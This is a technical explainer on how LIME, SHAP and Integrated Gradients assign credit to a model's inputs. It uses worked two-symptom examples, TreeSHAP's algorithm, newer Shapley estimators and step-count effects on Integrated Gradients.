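# SHAP and Integrated Gradients: how they assign credit to a model's inputs, and how they displaced LIME

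## What a feature attribution is, and how LIME computes one

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input a number, positive or negative, for its share in that output. If a model rates a loan applicant as a bad risk, an attribution method might assign most of the rating to a low income and a little to a recent missed payment. The three best-known methods are LIME, published in 2016, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both published in 2017.

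Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features and returns a score. A feature is one input, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. The score can be a price or the probability the model assigns to one class, such as "will default". A model that chooses among several classes has a score for each, and each score needs its own explanation.

Some models need no attribution method. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, so anyone can work out income's contribution from its weight and value. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Income may appear in dozens of those trees at different thresholds, and whether a given threshold matters depends on which branch the applicant's other features lead to. A neural network combines all its inputs in the first layer,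 then combines the results in later layers. Neither model has a single parameter that gives the effect of income. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a person can have the code and every coefficient of such a model and still be unable to say how it reached a particular prediction.

Avoiding these models means giving up predictive performance. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark for models of tabular data, found that boosted trees still performed strongly, and that deep networks matched them when given more computing time and combined into ensembles.

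An attribution for input $x$ is a vector $\phi(f, x)$ with one number per feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish it from explanation in general, which also includes rules and comparable examples. They also distinguish it from causal effect, which is what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world. Garreau and von Luxburg retell the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for asthmatic patients than for others, probably because hospitals had treated them fastest. An accurate attribution for that model gives asthma a negative share of the predicted risk, but treating that share as asthma's causal effect would be medically dangerous.

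These attributions are local, meaning each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, notes that a feature that matters a great deal overall may not matter for one particular applicant, and vice versa. To give users a global picture, the paper proposes showing them a small, varied selection of local explanations.

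Methods also differ in the access they need. Some only query the model, which means feeding it inputs and recording the scores. These are called model-agnostic because they work on any model, even one whose owner keeps its internals secret. Others need the model's gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. Decision trees have no useful gradients, because their score stays flat and then jumps. LIME only queries the model, Integrated Gradients needs gradients, and SHAP is a family of methods that includes both kinds.

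### The LIME algorithm

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Its premise is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may be simple near one input, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. LIME therefore fits a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near that input, and reads the attributions from the surrogate. The procedure has five steps.

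1. Represent the input as a row of switches, all on. Each switch stands for something a person can recognise, such as a word or a patch of an image, whatever numbers the model itself works with.
2. Make $N$ altered copies of the input by turning off random subsets of the switches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its scores.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy departs from the original.
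5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the switches, using only a few of them. Its coefficients are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the whole thing as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a class $G$ of simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$:

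$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The vector $z'$ holds the switches of one copy as ones and zeros, $z$ is the same copy in the form the model accepts, and $D$ is a distance function. The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original. If $\sigma$ is small, only near-identical copies count, and if it is very large, all copies count about equally.

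The penalty in the original paper is a hard limit, infinite for any surrogate that uses more than $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ exactly is intractable, so the paper's method selects $K$ features with the Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits those $K$ by least squares. According to its documentation, the LIME package instead fits a ridge regression by default, which shrinks coefficients without zeroing them. It chooses features by adding them one at a time when the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights.

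LIME runs the model $N$ times per explanation, however large the training data. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with $N = 5{,}000$ took under three seconds, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will approximate it well there. The switches may also be unable to represent what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain that label.

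### Switching off a word, a patch or a number

"Off" has to mean something concrete before anyone can run the model on a copy, and its meaning depends on the data.

LIME is simplest for text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the default software makes each altered copy of a document: it picks at random how many distinct words to remove, picks which ones, and deletes every occurrence of each. The copy's weight then depends only on the fraction of distinct words removed. At the default kernel width, a copy missing half its distinct words gets a weight of about 0.5, against 1 for the intact text, and a copy missing nine-tenths gets about 0.02. The original LIME paper featured a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words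 with no bearing on either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar colour. It then makes altered copies of the picture, giving each patch in each copy a 50% chance of being replaced with its own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that a patch of nearly uniform colour can get a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it, because the replacement hardly changes it. With about 100 patches, a typical number, nearly every copy has between 40 and 60 of them replaced. The default 1,000 copies therefore include almost none that look much like the original, so LIME fits its supposedly local surrogate mostly to half-erased pictures.

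The procedure is most complicated for tables, because a number such as income has no obvious "off" position. The default software splits each numerical feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For each copy and each feature, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from within it. The switch counts as on if the value falls in the same bin as the applicant's own, so a coefficient describes "income between 20,000 and 35,000" rather than the applicant's exact income. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out that two applicants whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while a tiny change that moves one of them across a bin boundary can alter the explanation completely. Because the software draws each feature separately, the copies also lose any correlation between features in the training data, and can include a twenty-year-old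 with thirty years of employment.

### Two symptoms, worked through

A model with only two inputs makes it possible to do LIME's sums by hand. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, used a sickness score that behaves oddly on purpose:

| Fever | Cough | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
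| yes | yes | 2 |

Suppose a patient has both symptoms and scores 2. Only four copies are possible, so suppose LIME uses each once, with no penalty on the coefficients. The surrogate is a linear function, $g = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{fever} + b_2 \cdot \text{cough}$, with each symptom coded 1 if present and 0 if absent.

Suppose all four copies have equal weight. The average score is $(5 + 2)/2 = 3.5$ with fever and $(0 + 5)/2 = 2.5$ without it. The best-fitting coefficient for fever is the difference, $+1$, and cough gets the same by symmetry. The line's predictions must average 3, the average of all four scores. Each symptom is present in half the copies, so each coefficient contributes 0.5 to that average, which gives $b_0 = 3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$. For the patient with both symptoms, the line predicts $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$, while the model gives 2.

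Now let the weight halve with each symptom removed. The patient counts 1, each single-symptom copy counts 1/2, and the copy with neither counts 1/4. The weighted average with fever is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5}{1 + \tfrac12} = 3,$$

and without fever it is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac14} = \frac{10}{3}.$$

The coefficient is now $3 - 10/3 = -1/3$, so each symptom is now credited with lowering the score instead of raising it, although the model and the patient haven't changed.

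Finally, suppose only the nearest copies count, meaning the patient and the two copies with one symptom removed. Removing the fever raises the score from 2 to 5, so the fever's coefficient approaches $2 - 5 = -3$, and so does the cough's. The line is $8 - 3 \cdot \text{fever} - 3 \cdot \text{cough}$. It matches the model exactly on those three cases but predicts 8 for a healthy person, whom the model scores 0.

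| Weight after each removal | Attribution of each symptom | Line's score for the patient (model: 2) | Weighted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | $+1$ | 4 | 0.11 |
| halved | $-1/3$ | 2.89 | 0.02 |
| close to zero | near $-3$ | near 2 | near 1 |

The attributions vary this much because fever has two effects in this model. It adds 5 when there is no cough and subtracts 3 when there is one. A linear model has only one coefficient per symptom, so LIME has to average the two effects, with weights set by the kernel. If each removal multiplies a copy's weight by $r$, the weighted average is $(5r - 3)/(1 + r)$, which changes sign at $r = 0.6$. The sign of fever's attribution therefore depends on the kernel width, a constant that few users will ever look at. The software's documented default width for tables is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features. With two features and the weighting formula that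 Garreau and von Luxburg give, that makes $r$ about 0.64 and the attribution about $+0.13$. They report the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would make the attribution $+0.34$.

### How much the kernel width matters outside the toy

This also happens outside contrived models. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in a real text explanation as they varied the kernel width. The coefficient was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25. They knew of no principled way to choose the width. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that certain widths make a coefficient zero.

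Narrowing the kernel makes the surrogate more local, but it leaves most copies with almost no weight, so the fit depends on only a few. LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input give somewhat different coefficients. In theory, the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number needed to guarantee that they are close to those values rises steeply as the kernel narrows or the number of features increases. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists instability among its main problems.

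LIME has some guarantees. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear, tabular LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature the model doesn't use gets zero, up to sampling noise. But they also found artefacts that could mislead a user when the model is built from rectangular regions, such as a decision tree.

Another easy check is to compare the surrogate's prediction for the original input with the model's score. The prediction is just the surrogate's intercept plus all its coefficients, and *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier theoretical analysis, suggests treating the gap as a hint about reliability. The software computes this prediction along with the surrogate's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. In the two-symptom case, both the gap and $R^2$ indicate a problem for the first two weightings.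 Neither does for the third, where the line fits its tiny neighbourhood almost perfectly but fails badly one step beyond it.

Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's kernel had been chosen by rule of thumb, and they proposed deriving it from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Eight years after their paper, Knab and colleagues still describe LIME as one of the most widely adopted explanation techniques. It is therefore unclear whether practitioners stopped using LIME as their default and, if they did, whether the reason was the arbitrary kernel or something like speed or better software. A second question, what an attribution reveals about the inputs a model used, applies to LIME's rivals as much as to LIME. The values $+1$, $-1/3$ and $-3$ are all correct solutions to a stated fitting problem about the same patient, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution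 method rests on choices like those behind these values.

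## How SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs

LIME's attributions for the patient with two symptoms depended on weights set by the kernel width. SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", takes its weights from game theory instead.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the underlying rule in the early 1950s, for players who earn a payoff together and have to divide it. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and that each receives whatever their arrival adds to the total. That amount depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every order in which the group could assemble. In SHAP, the players are features and the payoff is the model's score. If $N$ is the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ present, then feature $i$ receives

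$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In the two-symptom case, where either symptom alone scores 5 and both together score 2, there are only two orders to consider:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
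|---|---|---|
| fever first | $5 - 0 = +5$ | $2 - 5 = -3$ |
| cough first | $2 - 5 = -3$ | $5 - 0 = +5$ |
| average | $+1$ | $+1$ |

The two attributions sum to 2, the difference between the patient's score and a healthy person's.

LIME also gave $+1$ each when all copies had equal weight, because the model had only two features. Suppose a different model gives 60 to a patient with three symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Whichever symptom joins last adds the full 60, and each is last in a third of the orders, so SHAP gives each symptom 20. LIME with equal weights on all eight copies gives each symptom 15, and its line predicts 30 for the patient whom the model gives 60.

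Others had used Shapley values to explain models before SHAP. Lipovetsky and Conklin applied them to the inputs of linear regressions in 2001, which meant retraining the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) avoided the retraining by filling in absent features from the training data, and they estimated each Shapley value from a random sample of the terms in its sum. Datta, Sen and Zick independently proposed a nearly identical estimator in 2016. Lundberg and Lee added an argument that every method of LIME's kind should return Shapley values, and a more efficient way to estimate them.

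### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee called a method additive if its explanation, like LIME's, is a constant plus one number for each switch that is on, and they counted six such methods in the literature. They then asked for three properties:

- **Completeness**, which they call local accuracy: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction $v(\varnothing)$, the score with every feature absent.
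- **Missingness**: a feature that is already absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency**: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, the feature's attribution doesn't fall.

LIME violates the first whenever its line does not pass through the model's score for the original input, as happened under two of the three weightings in the two-symptom case.

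Lundberg and Lee's theorem is that only Shapley values have all three properties. It draws on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, who also assumed symmetry, the condition that two features which always add the same amount get the same credit. Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry as redundant, but the three properties as they printed them don't quite suffice without it. For example, the rule "fever always joins first" gives fever $+5$ and cough $-3$. These add up to 2, an absent symptom would get zero, and a model in which fever adds more could only raise fever's credit. The rule therefore has all three properties, but it isn't the Shapley value. Symmetry rules it out, and is hard to object to when nothing distinguishes the two symptoms.

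The result also depends on two choices made beforehand. One is the additive form, which gives each feature a single number. The other is how features are removed, because the theorem holds for a given $v$ and the attributions change when $v$ does. So far, an absent symptom has meant that the person doesn't have it. Suppose it instead means that the symptom is unknown, and SHAP fills it in from background data where half the people have each symptom, independently of the other. The reference prediction is then the average of the four scores, 3. With only the fever known, the score is the average of 5 and 2, or 3.5. With both symptoms known, it is still 2. Fever adds 0.5 if it joins first and subtracts 1.5 if it joins second, so its attribution is the average of these changes, $-0.5$. The cough's attribution is the same.

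For this patient and this model, $+1$ is the unique Shapley value when the comparison is with a healthy person, and $-0.5$ is the unique value when it is with an average one. Sarpong and Commey say that how to define a feature's absence is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The choice is even harder when features are correlated, because the user must then decide whether the filled-in values should depend on the features kept.

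### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP came from asking which settings would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found that it takes three changes. The first is to drop the penalty for complexity. The second is to force the line to match the model exactly at two points, the original input and the copy with everything switched off. The third is to weight each remaining copy by the number $s$ of its switches that are on:

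$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The formula is infinite at $s = 0$ and $s = M$, which is another way of stating the second change.

Unlike LIME's weights, Kernel SHAP's weights fall and then rise again as a copy moves further from the original. With ten features, a copy with nine switches on has a weight of 0.1, a copy with five on has about 0.0014, and a copy with only one on has 0.1 again. The copies with the most weight therefore show what a feature adds when almost all the others are present or almost all are absent. Kernel SHAP explains the whole change in the prediction from the reference to the input, so it is not local in LIME's sense, and it has no kernel width to set.

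A short derivation shows why these weights work. At the best fit, moving a little credit from feature $j$ to feature $i$ cannot reduce the weighted error. That condition simplifies to

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{\sum_S \pi(|S|+1)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_S \pi(|S|+1)},$$

where $S$ runs over the sets that contain neither feature. The difference between two coefficients is thus a weighted average of how much more $i$ adds than $j$ to the same set. Subtracting one Shapley value from another gives a weighted average of the same quantities, in which every size of $S$ has the same total weight. The kernel $\pi$ is the one that gives every size the same total weight in the regression too. So the differences between the coefficients equal the differences between the Shapley values. The fixed end points make both sets of numbers add up to the same total, so the numbers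 themselves must be equal.

In the two-symptom case, the end points set the constant to 0 and make the two coefficients sum to 2. The single-symptom copies both have weight $\tfrac12$, so the regression minimises

$$\tfrac12(5 - \phi_{\text{fever}})^2 + \tfrac12(5 - \phi_{\text{cough}})^2.$$

Substituting $\phi_{\text{cough}} = 2 - \phi_{\text{fever}}$ turns the second term into $\tfrac12(3 + \phi_{\text{fever}})^2$, and the sum is smallest at $\phi_{\text{fever}} = 1$, so the fever and the cough each get 1. SHAP's general-purpose estimator is therefore LIME with different weights, no penalty and two fixed points. While writing their paper, Lundberg and Lee noticed that a 1988 econometrics paper by Charnes and colleagues contained an equivalent regression.

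The line still fits this model badly. For a patient with only a fever, it predicts 1, while the model predicts 5. In LIME, a gap between the line and the model at the original input is a useful warning of a poor fit. Kernel SHAP forces the two to match there, so the gap is always zero and users can't use it to judge the fit between the baseline and the original input.

The full regression also needs $2^M$ copies, which is about a billion for 30 features. Kernel SHAP fits a random sample of them, so its attributions vary from run to run, as LIME's do. The SHAP package reduces this variation by pairing each set of features it draws with the complementary set, and by using every set of a given size when the sample is large enough to include them all. If the reference is a set of background rows, the package needs even more computation, because it has to run the model on each copy once per row.

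### TreeSHAP

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact SHAP values from the structure of a decision tree or a sum of trees, without sampling.

One of their examples is a tree that gives 80 to a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to anyone else. It splits on fever first and then on cough, and half the training cases take each branch at each split. The calculation of $v(S)$ starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a feature in $S$, it follows the patient's own branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training cases that went each way. This gives 20 with neither symptom known, 40 with either one known and 80 with both. Each symptom adds 20 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so each gets the average, 30. Together,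 the two attributions account for the rise from the average score of 20 to the patient's 80.

An older heuristic, which Ando Saabas described in a 2014 blog post, uses only one order. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average score. Here it gives fever 20 and cough 40. Now suppose the model changes so that a cough adds 10 whether or not the patient has a fever. A patient with only a cough then scores 10, and one with both symptoms scores 90. The tree for this model splits on cough first.

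| | Fever, original tree | Cough, original tree | Fever, changed tree | Cough, changed tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas heuristic | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in the changed tree, and SHAP raises its attribution from 30 to 35. The heuristic cuts it from 40 to 25 because it follows the order of the splits, which changed with the model. This violates consistency. Lundberg and colleagues showed that two standard measures of a feature's importance over a whole dataset fail in the same way. One counts the splits on a feature, and the other adds up how much those splits reduce the error.

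Working out $v(S)$ separately for every subset is easy with two features and hopeless with a hundred. TreeSHAP gets the same result by sending all the subsets down the tree together:

1. At each split, the patient's own branch receives every subset that contains the split feature. The subsets that lack the feature divide between the two branches in proportion to the training cases.
2. The algorithm keeps a separate running total for each size of subset, because the Shapley weight depends on size.
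3. If a path splits on the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes the first division before making the second.
4. At each leaf, every feature on the path gets a share of the leaf's score, equal to the difference between the flow that arrives with the feature known and the flow that arrives without it.
5. The attributions for a sum of trees are the sums of the attributions for each tree.

In the changed tree, consider the cough's share of the leaf that scores 90. With the cough known, the patient certainly takes the branch that leads there. Without it, only half the flow does, a difference of $\tfrac12$. The fever on the same path is known in half the orders, when all the flow passes, and unknown in the other half, when half of it does. That averages $\tfrac34$, so the cough's share is $90 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 = 33.75$. The same steps give the rest:

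| Leaf | Score | Share to cough | Share to fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cough, no fever | 10 | $+1.25$ | $-3.75$ |
| cough and fever | 90 | $+33.75$ | $+33.75$ |
| total | | $35$ | $30$ |

Fever gets a negative share of the second leaf because knowing that the patient has a fever rules that leaf out.

For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth at most $D$, the algorithm's running time grows as $TLD^2$, compared with $TL2^M$ for the subset-by-subset calculation. With 1,000 full trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the first expression is about $10^8$ and the second about $10^{36}$. Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model of that size in 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) checked the algorithm's output against the brute-force answer on thousands of random models and datasets with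 fewer than 15 features.

The 2019 paper also estimated how long sampling would take on real data. For a kidney-disease model with 333 features, reducing the sampling noise to 1% of the tenth-largest attribution across all 10,745 patient visits would have taken almost two days of processor time. Sampling at that speed is practical for a few predictions but slow for routine work. For tabular data, where boosted trees are still among the strongest models, TreeSHAP removed the noise and most of the computing time. It has this advantage over both Kernel SHAP and LIME because it uses the structure of the trees, which they do not use.

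Lundberg and colleagues added a second version of the algorithm that fills in absent features from background data. It compares the input with one background row at a time and averages the results, so its running time grows with the number of rows, of which they used 200. Both versions compute exact Shapley values, but they define absence differently, so they can give different attributions for the same prediction.

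### Linear models and neural networks

Linear models need no algorithm at all. If the score is $b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]),$$

its weight times its distance from the average. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's risk score by half a point for every thousand of income, and the average income is 40,000. An applicant on 30,000 gets $-0.5 \times (30 - 40) = +5$ points of risk from income. The constant that completes the sum is the score of an average applicant, $b + \sum_j w_j \mathbb{E}[x_j]$, although Lundberg and Lee print it as $b$ alone.

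Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that works backwards from the output and divides each unit's change from a reference value among the unit's inputs. DeepLIFT used heuristic rules for this division, which Deep SHAP replaces with the Shapley values of each small component. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two inputs, 5 and 4, each with an expected value of 0. If the first input joins first, it adds 5 and the second adds nothing. If it joins second, it adds 1 to the other's 4. Averaging over the two orders gives the inputs 3 and 2. Dividing each by its input's distance from the expected value gives slopes of 0.6 and 0.5, which Deep SHAP multiplies by the slopes of later layers, as in the chain rule of calculus. If the next layer triples the unit's output, the inputs get $3 \times 0.6 \times 5 = 9$ and $3 \times 0.5 \times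 4 = 6$. These values are exact because tripling is linear. When non-linear components feed into each other, the chained slopes only approximate the network's Shapley values.

### Newer estimators

Computing Shapley values without special assumptions still requires sampling if the model is neither linear nor a tree. Kernel SHAP samples sets of features in proportion to their weights in the regression, which favours very small and very large sets. With ten features, it draws sets of one about 2.8 times as often as sets of five. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) called this choice heuristic and sampled by leverage score instead. A row's leverage score measures how much the row can influence a least-squares fit. In this regression, each row represents a set of features, and its score is one divided by the number of sets of that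 size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random set of that size.

Musco and Witter proved that their method comes close to the best possible fit with a number of model runs roughly proportional to $M \log M$. Kernel SHAP had no comparable guarantee when they first submitted the paper, though they note that Chen and colleagues have since proved one. Musco and Witter tested their method on boosted trees because TreeSHAP can compute the exact attributions for those models. The table gives the mean error on three of their eight datasets, with ten model runs per feature. The error is the squared distance from the exact attributions, divided by the squared size of those attributions.

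| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

On the Adult data, the package's attributions are off by about 10% of their overall size, and Leverage SHAP's by about 6%, measured by the square root of the squared error. Averaged over the eight datasets, Leverage SHAP cut the package's squared error by about half. On Adult and Communities, the package's existing refinements had already brought a larger improvement.

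Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, reintroduced a surrogate. They fit boosted trees to the sampled scores, with the switches as inputs, and compute the trees' Shapley values exactly. They then use the samples to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the scores and the trees' predictions, and add the two sets of values. This works because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. The estimate is unbiased, however poor the trees are, if the method corrects each set of trees using only samples those trees were not trained on.

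They report errors up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's, up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, and up to 11 times lower than those of Permutation SHAP, which averages over randomly drawn joining orders. With few samples, however, the tree-based version does worse than Kernel SHAP, because trees trained on a handful of copies approximate the model poorly. The inventors of both new methods ran these comparisons themselves. The errors are distances from the exact Shapley values for a given $v$, so a better estimator reduces the noise but does not change the definition of absence.

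### Separating interactions

Even an exact value of $+1$ for fever hides its two opposite effects. Lundberg and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with SHAP interaction values, which give a number to every pair of features as well as to every feature. For two features, the interaction is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$v(\{\text{fever, cough}\}) - v(\{\text{fever}\}) - v(\{\text{cough}\}) + v(\varnothing) = 2 - 5 - 5 + 0 = -8$$

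With more features, the method averages this quantity over sets of the others, much as the Shapley formula does. It then splits the result equally between the two features and subtracts each half from the ordinary attribution to leave a main effect:

| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | $+5$ | $-4$ |
| Cough | $-4$ | $+5$ |

Each row adds up to that symptom's attribution of $+1$, and the whole table adds up to 2. The table shows that each symptom alone raises the score by 5 and that their interaction lowers it by 8, which a single number per symptom could not show.

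The drawback is the number of pairs, which reaches 4,950 for a model with 100 features. For trees, the calculation takes roughly $M$ times as long as ordinary TreeSHAP. For the kidney-disease data, the 2019 paper estimated that computing interactions by sampling would take over three years of processor time.

*shapiq* (2024), which presents a software package for Shapley interactions, includes a collection of benchmark games for testing estimators. For games with up to 16 players, the collection stores the payoff of every possible set of players. A game with 14 features as players has 16,384 such sets. A developer can then compare an estimator's output with the exact answer without running a model.

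### From single predictions to whole models

Once explaining a prediction takes a fraction of a second, a user can explain every row of a dataset and plot the results. The simplest global measure of a feature's importance is the average size of its attributions, ignoring their signs. Its weakness is that a feature that shifts everyone's score by 0.1 gets the same average as one that shifts the score by 10 for one person in a hundred.

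SHAP's summary plot shows the two separately. It gives each feature a horizontal line, with the most important features at the top, and puts one dot on the line for each person. The dot's position shows the feature's attribution for that person, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was low or high. Dots pile up where many people have similar attributions.

Lundberg and colleagues drew a SHAP summary plot for a boosted-tree model of mortality, trained on 9,932 people from an American health survey with up to 20 years of follow-up. Age was at the top, and its colours changed smoothly from the low-risk end to the high-risk end. Systolic blood pressure had almost no effect for most people but a large one for a minority with high readings. Most of the medical measurements had long tails to the right and none to the left, meaning that an extreme value could raise the predicted risk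 a great deal but no value could lower it much. A bar chart of averages would have hidden both patterns. The horizontal axis is in the model's own units, here the logarithm of relative risk, so an attribution of 0.5 doesn't mean half a percentage point or a 50% chance.

A dependence plot shows one feature in detail. Each dot is again a person, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical. For a linear model with independent features, the dots would lie on a straight line. In the mortality model, the dots for blood pressure followed a curve, with a vertical spread at each reading caused by interactions, since a reading's contribution also depends on the person's other features. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. When the researchers used the interaction values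 to plot only the main effect of blood pressure, most of the spread disappeared, and most of the removed spread appeared in the plot of its interaction with age.

The 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues used the same technique on age and sex. In their mortality model, which covered 14,407 people, being male raised the predicted risk at every age, so the ordinary attributions for sex showed little more than a constant increase for men. The interaction values showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at around age 60. The researchers hypothesized that heart disease in men near that age might explain the peak, but the plot describes only the model's predictions.

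## How Integrated Gradients divides a prediction among the inputs

Kernel SHAP and LIME use only a model's outputs on altered inputs, so they need many runs when a neural network has thousands of features. A neural network also has a gradient, which consists of one slope per feature. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), which is based on these slopes.

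In a linear model the slopes are just the weights, and people who debug such models often multiply each weight by the feature's value. Doing the same with a network's gradient fails wherever the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is a standard component of neural networks that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. So $f$ rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, the score rises by 1, and $x$ is the only feature that could have raised it. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit. Garreau and Mardaoui show the same flattening in Google's Inception image network for high-confidence predictions.

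### Adding up slopes along a line

IG moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the point at $\alpha$ is $x = 2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the integral is $\tfrac12$. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which is the whole rise in the score.

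Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

With 20 steps, the points are $x = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 2$. The slope is 1 at the first nine points. The tenth is at the corner, $x = 1$, where common software sets the slope to 0. The sum is therefore $2 \times \tfrac{9}{20} = 0.9$. It omits the function's rise between $x = 0.9$ and $x = 1$ because each step uses the slope at its far end.

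| Steps | Attribution (exact value: 1) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.993 |

A user can detect this error without knowing the exact attributions, because completeness requires them to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which takes two runs of the model to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is further off. In this example, 20 steps are too few and 40 are just enough. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was highly non-linear. The check covers only the total, so it can miss errors in two features that cancel each other out.

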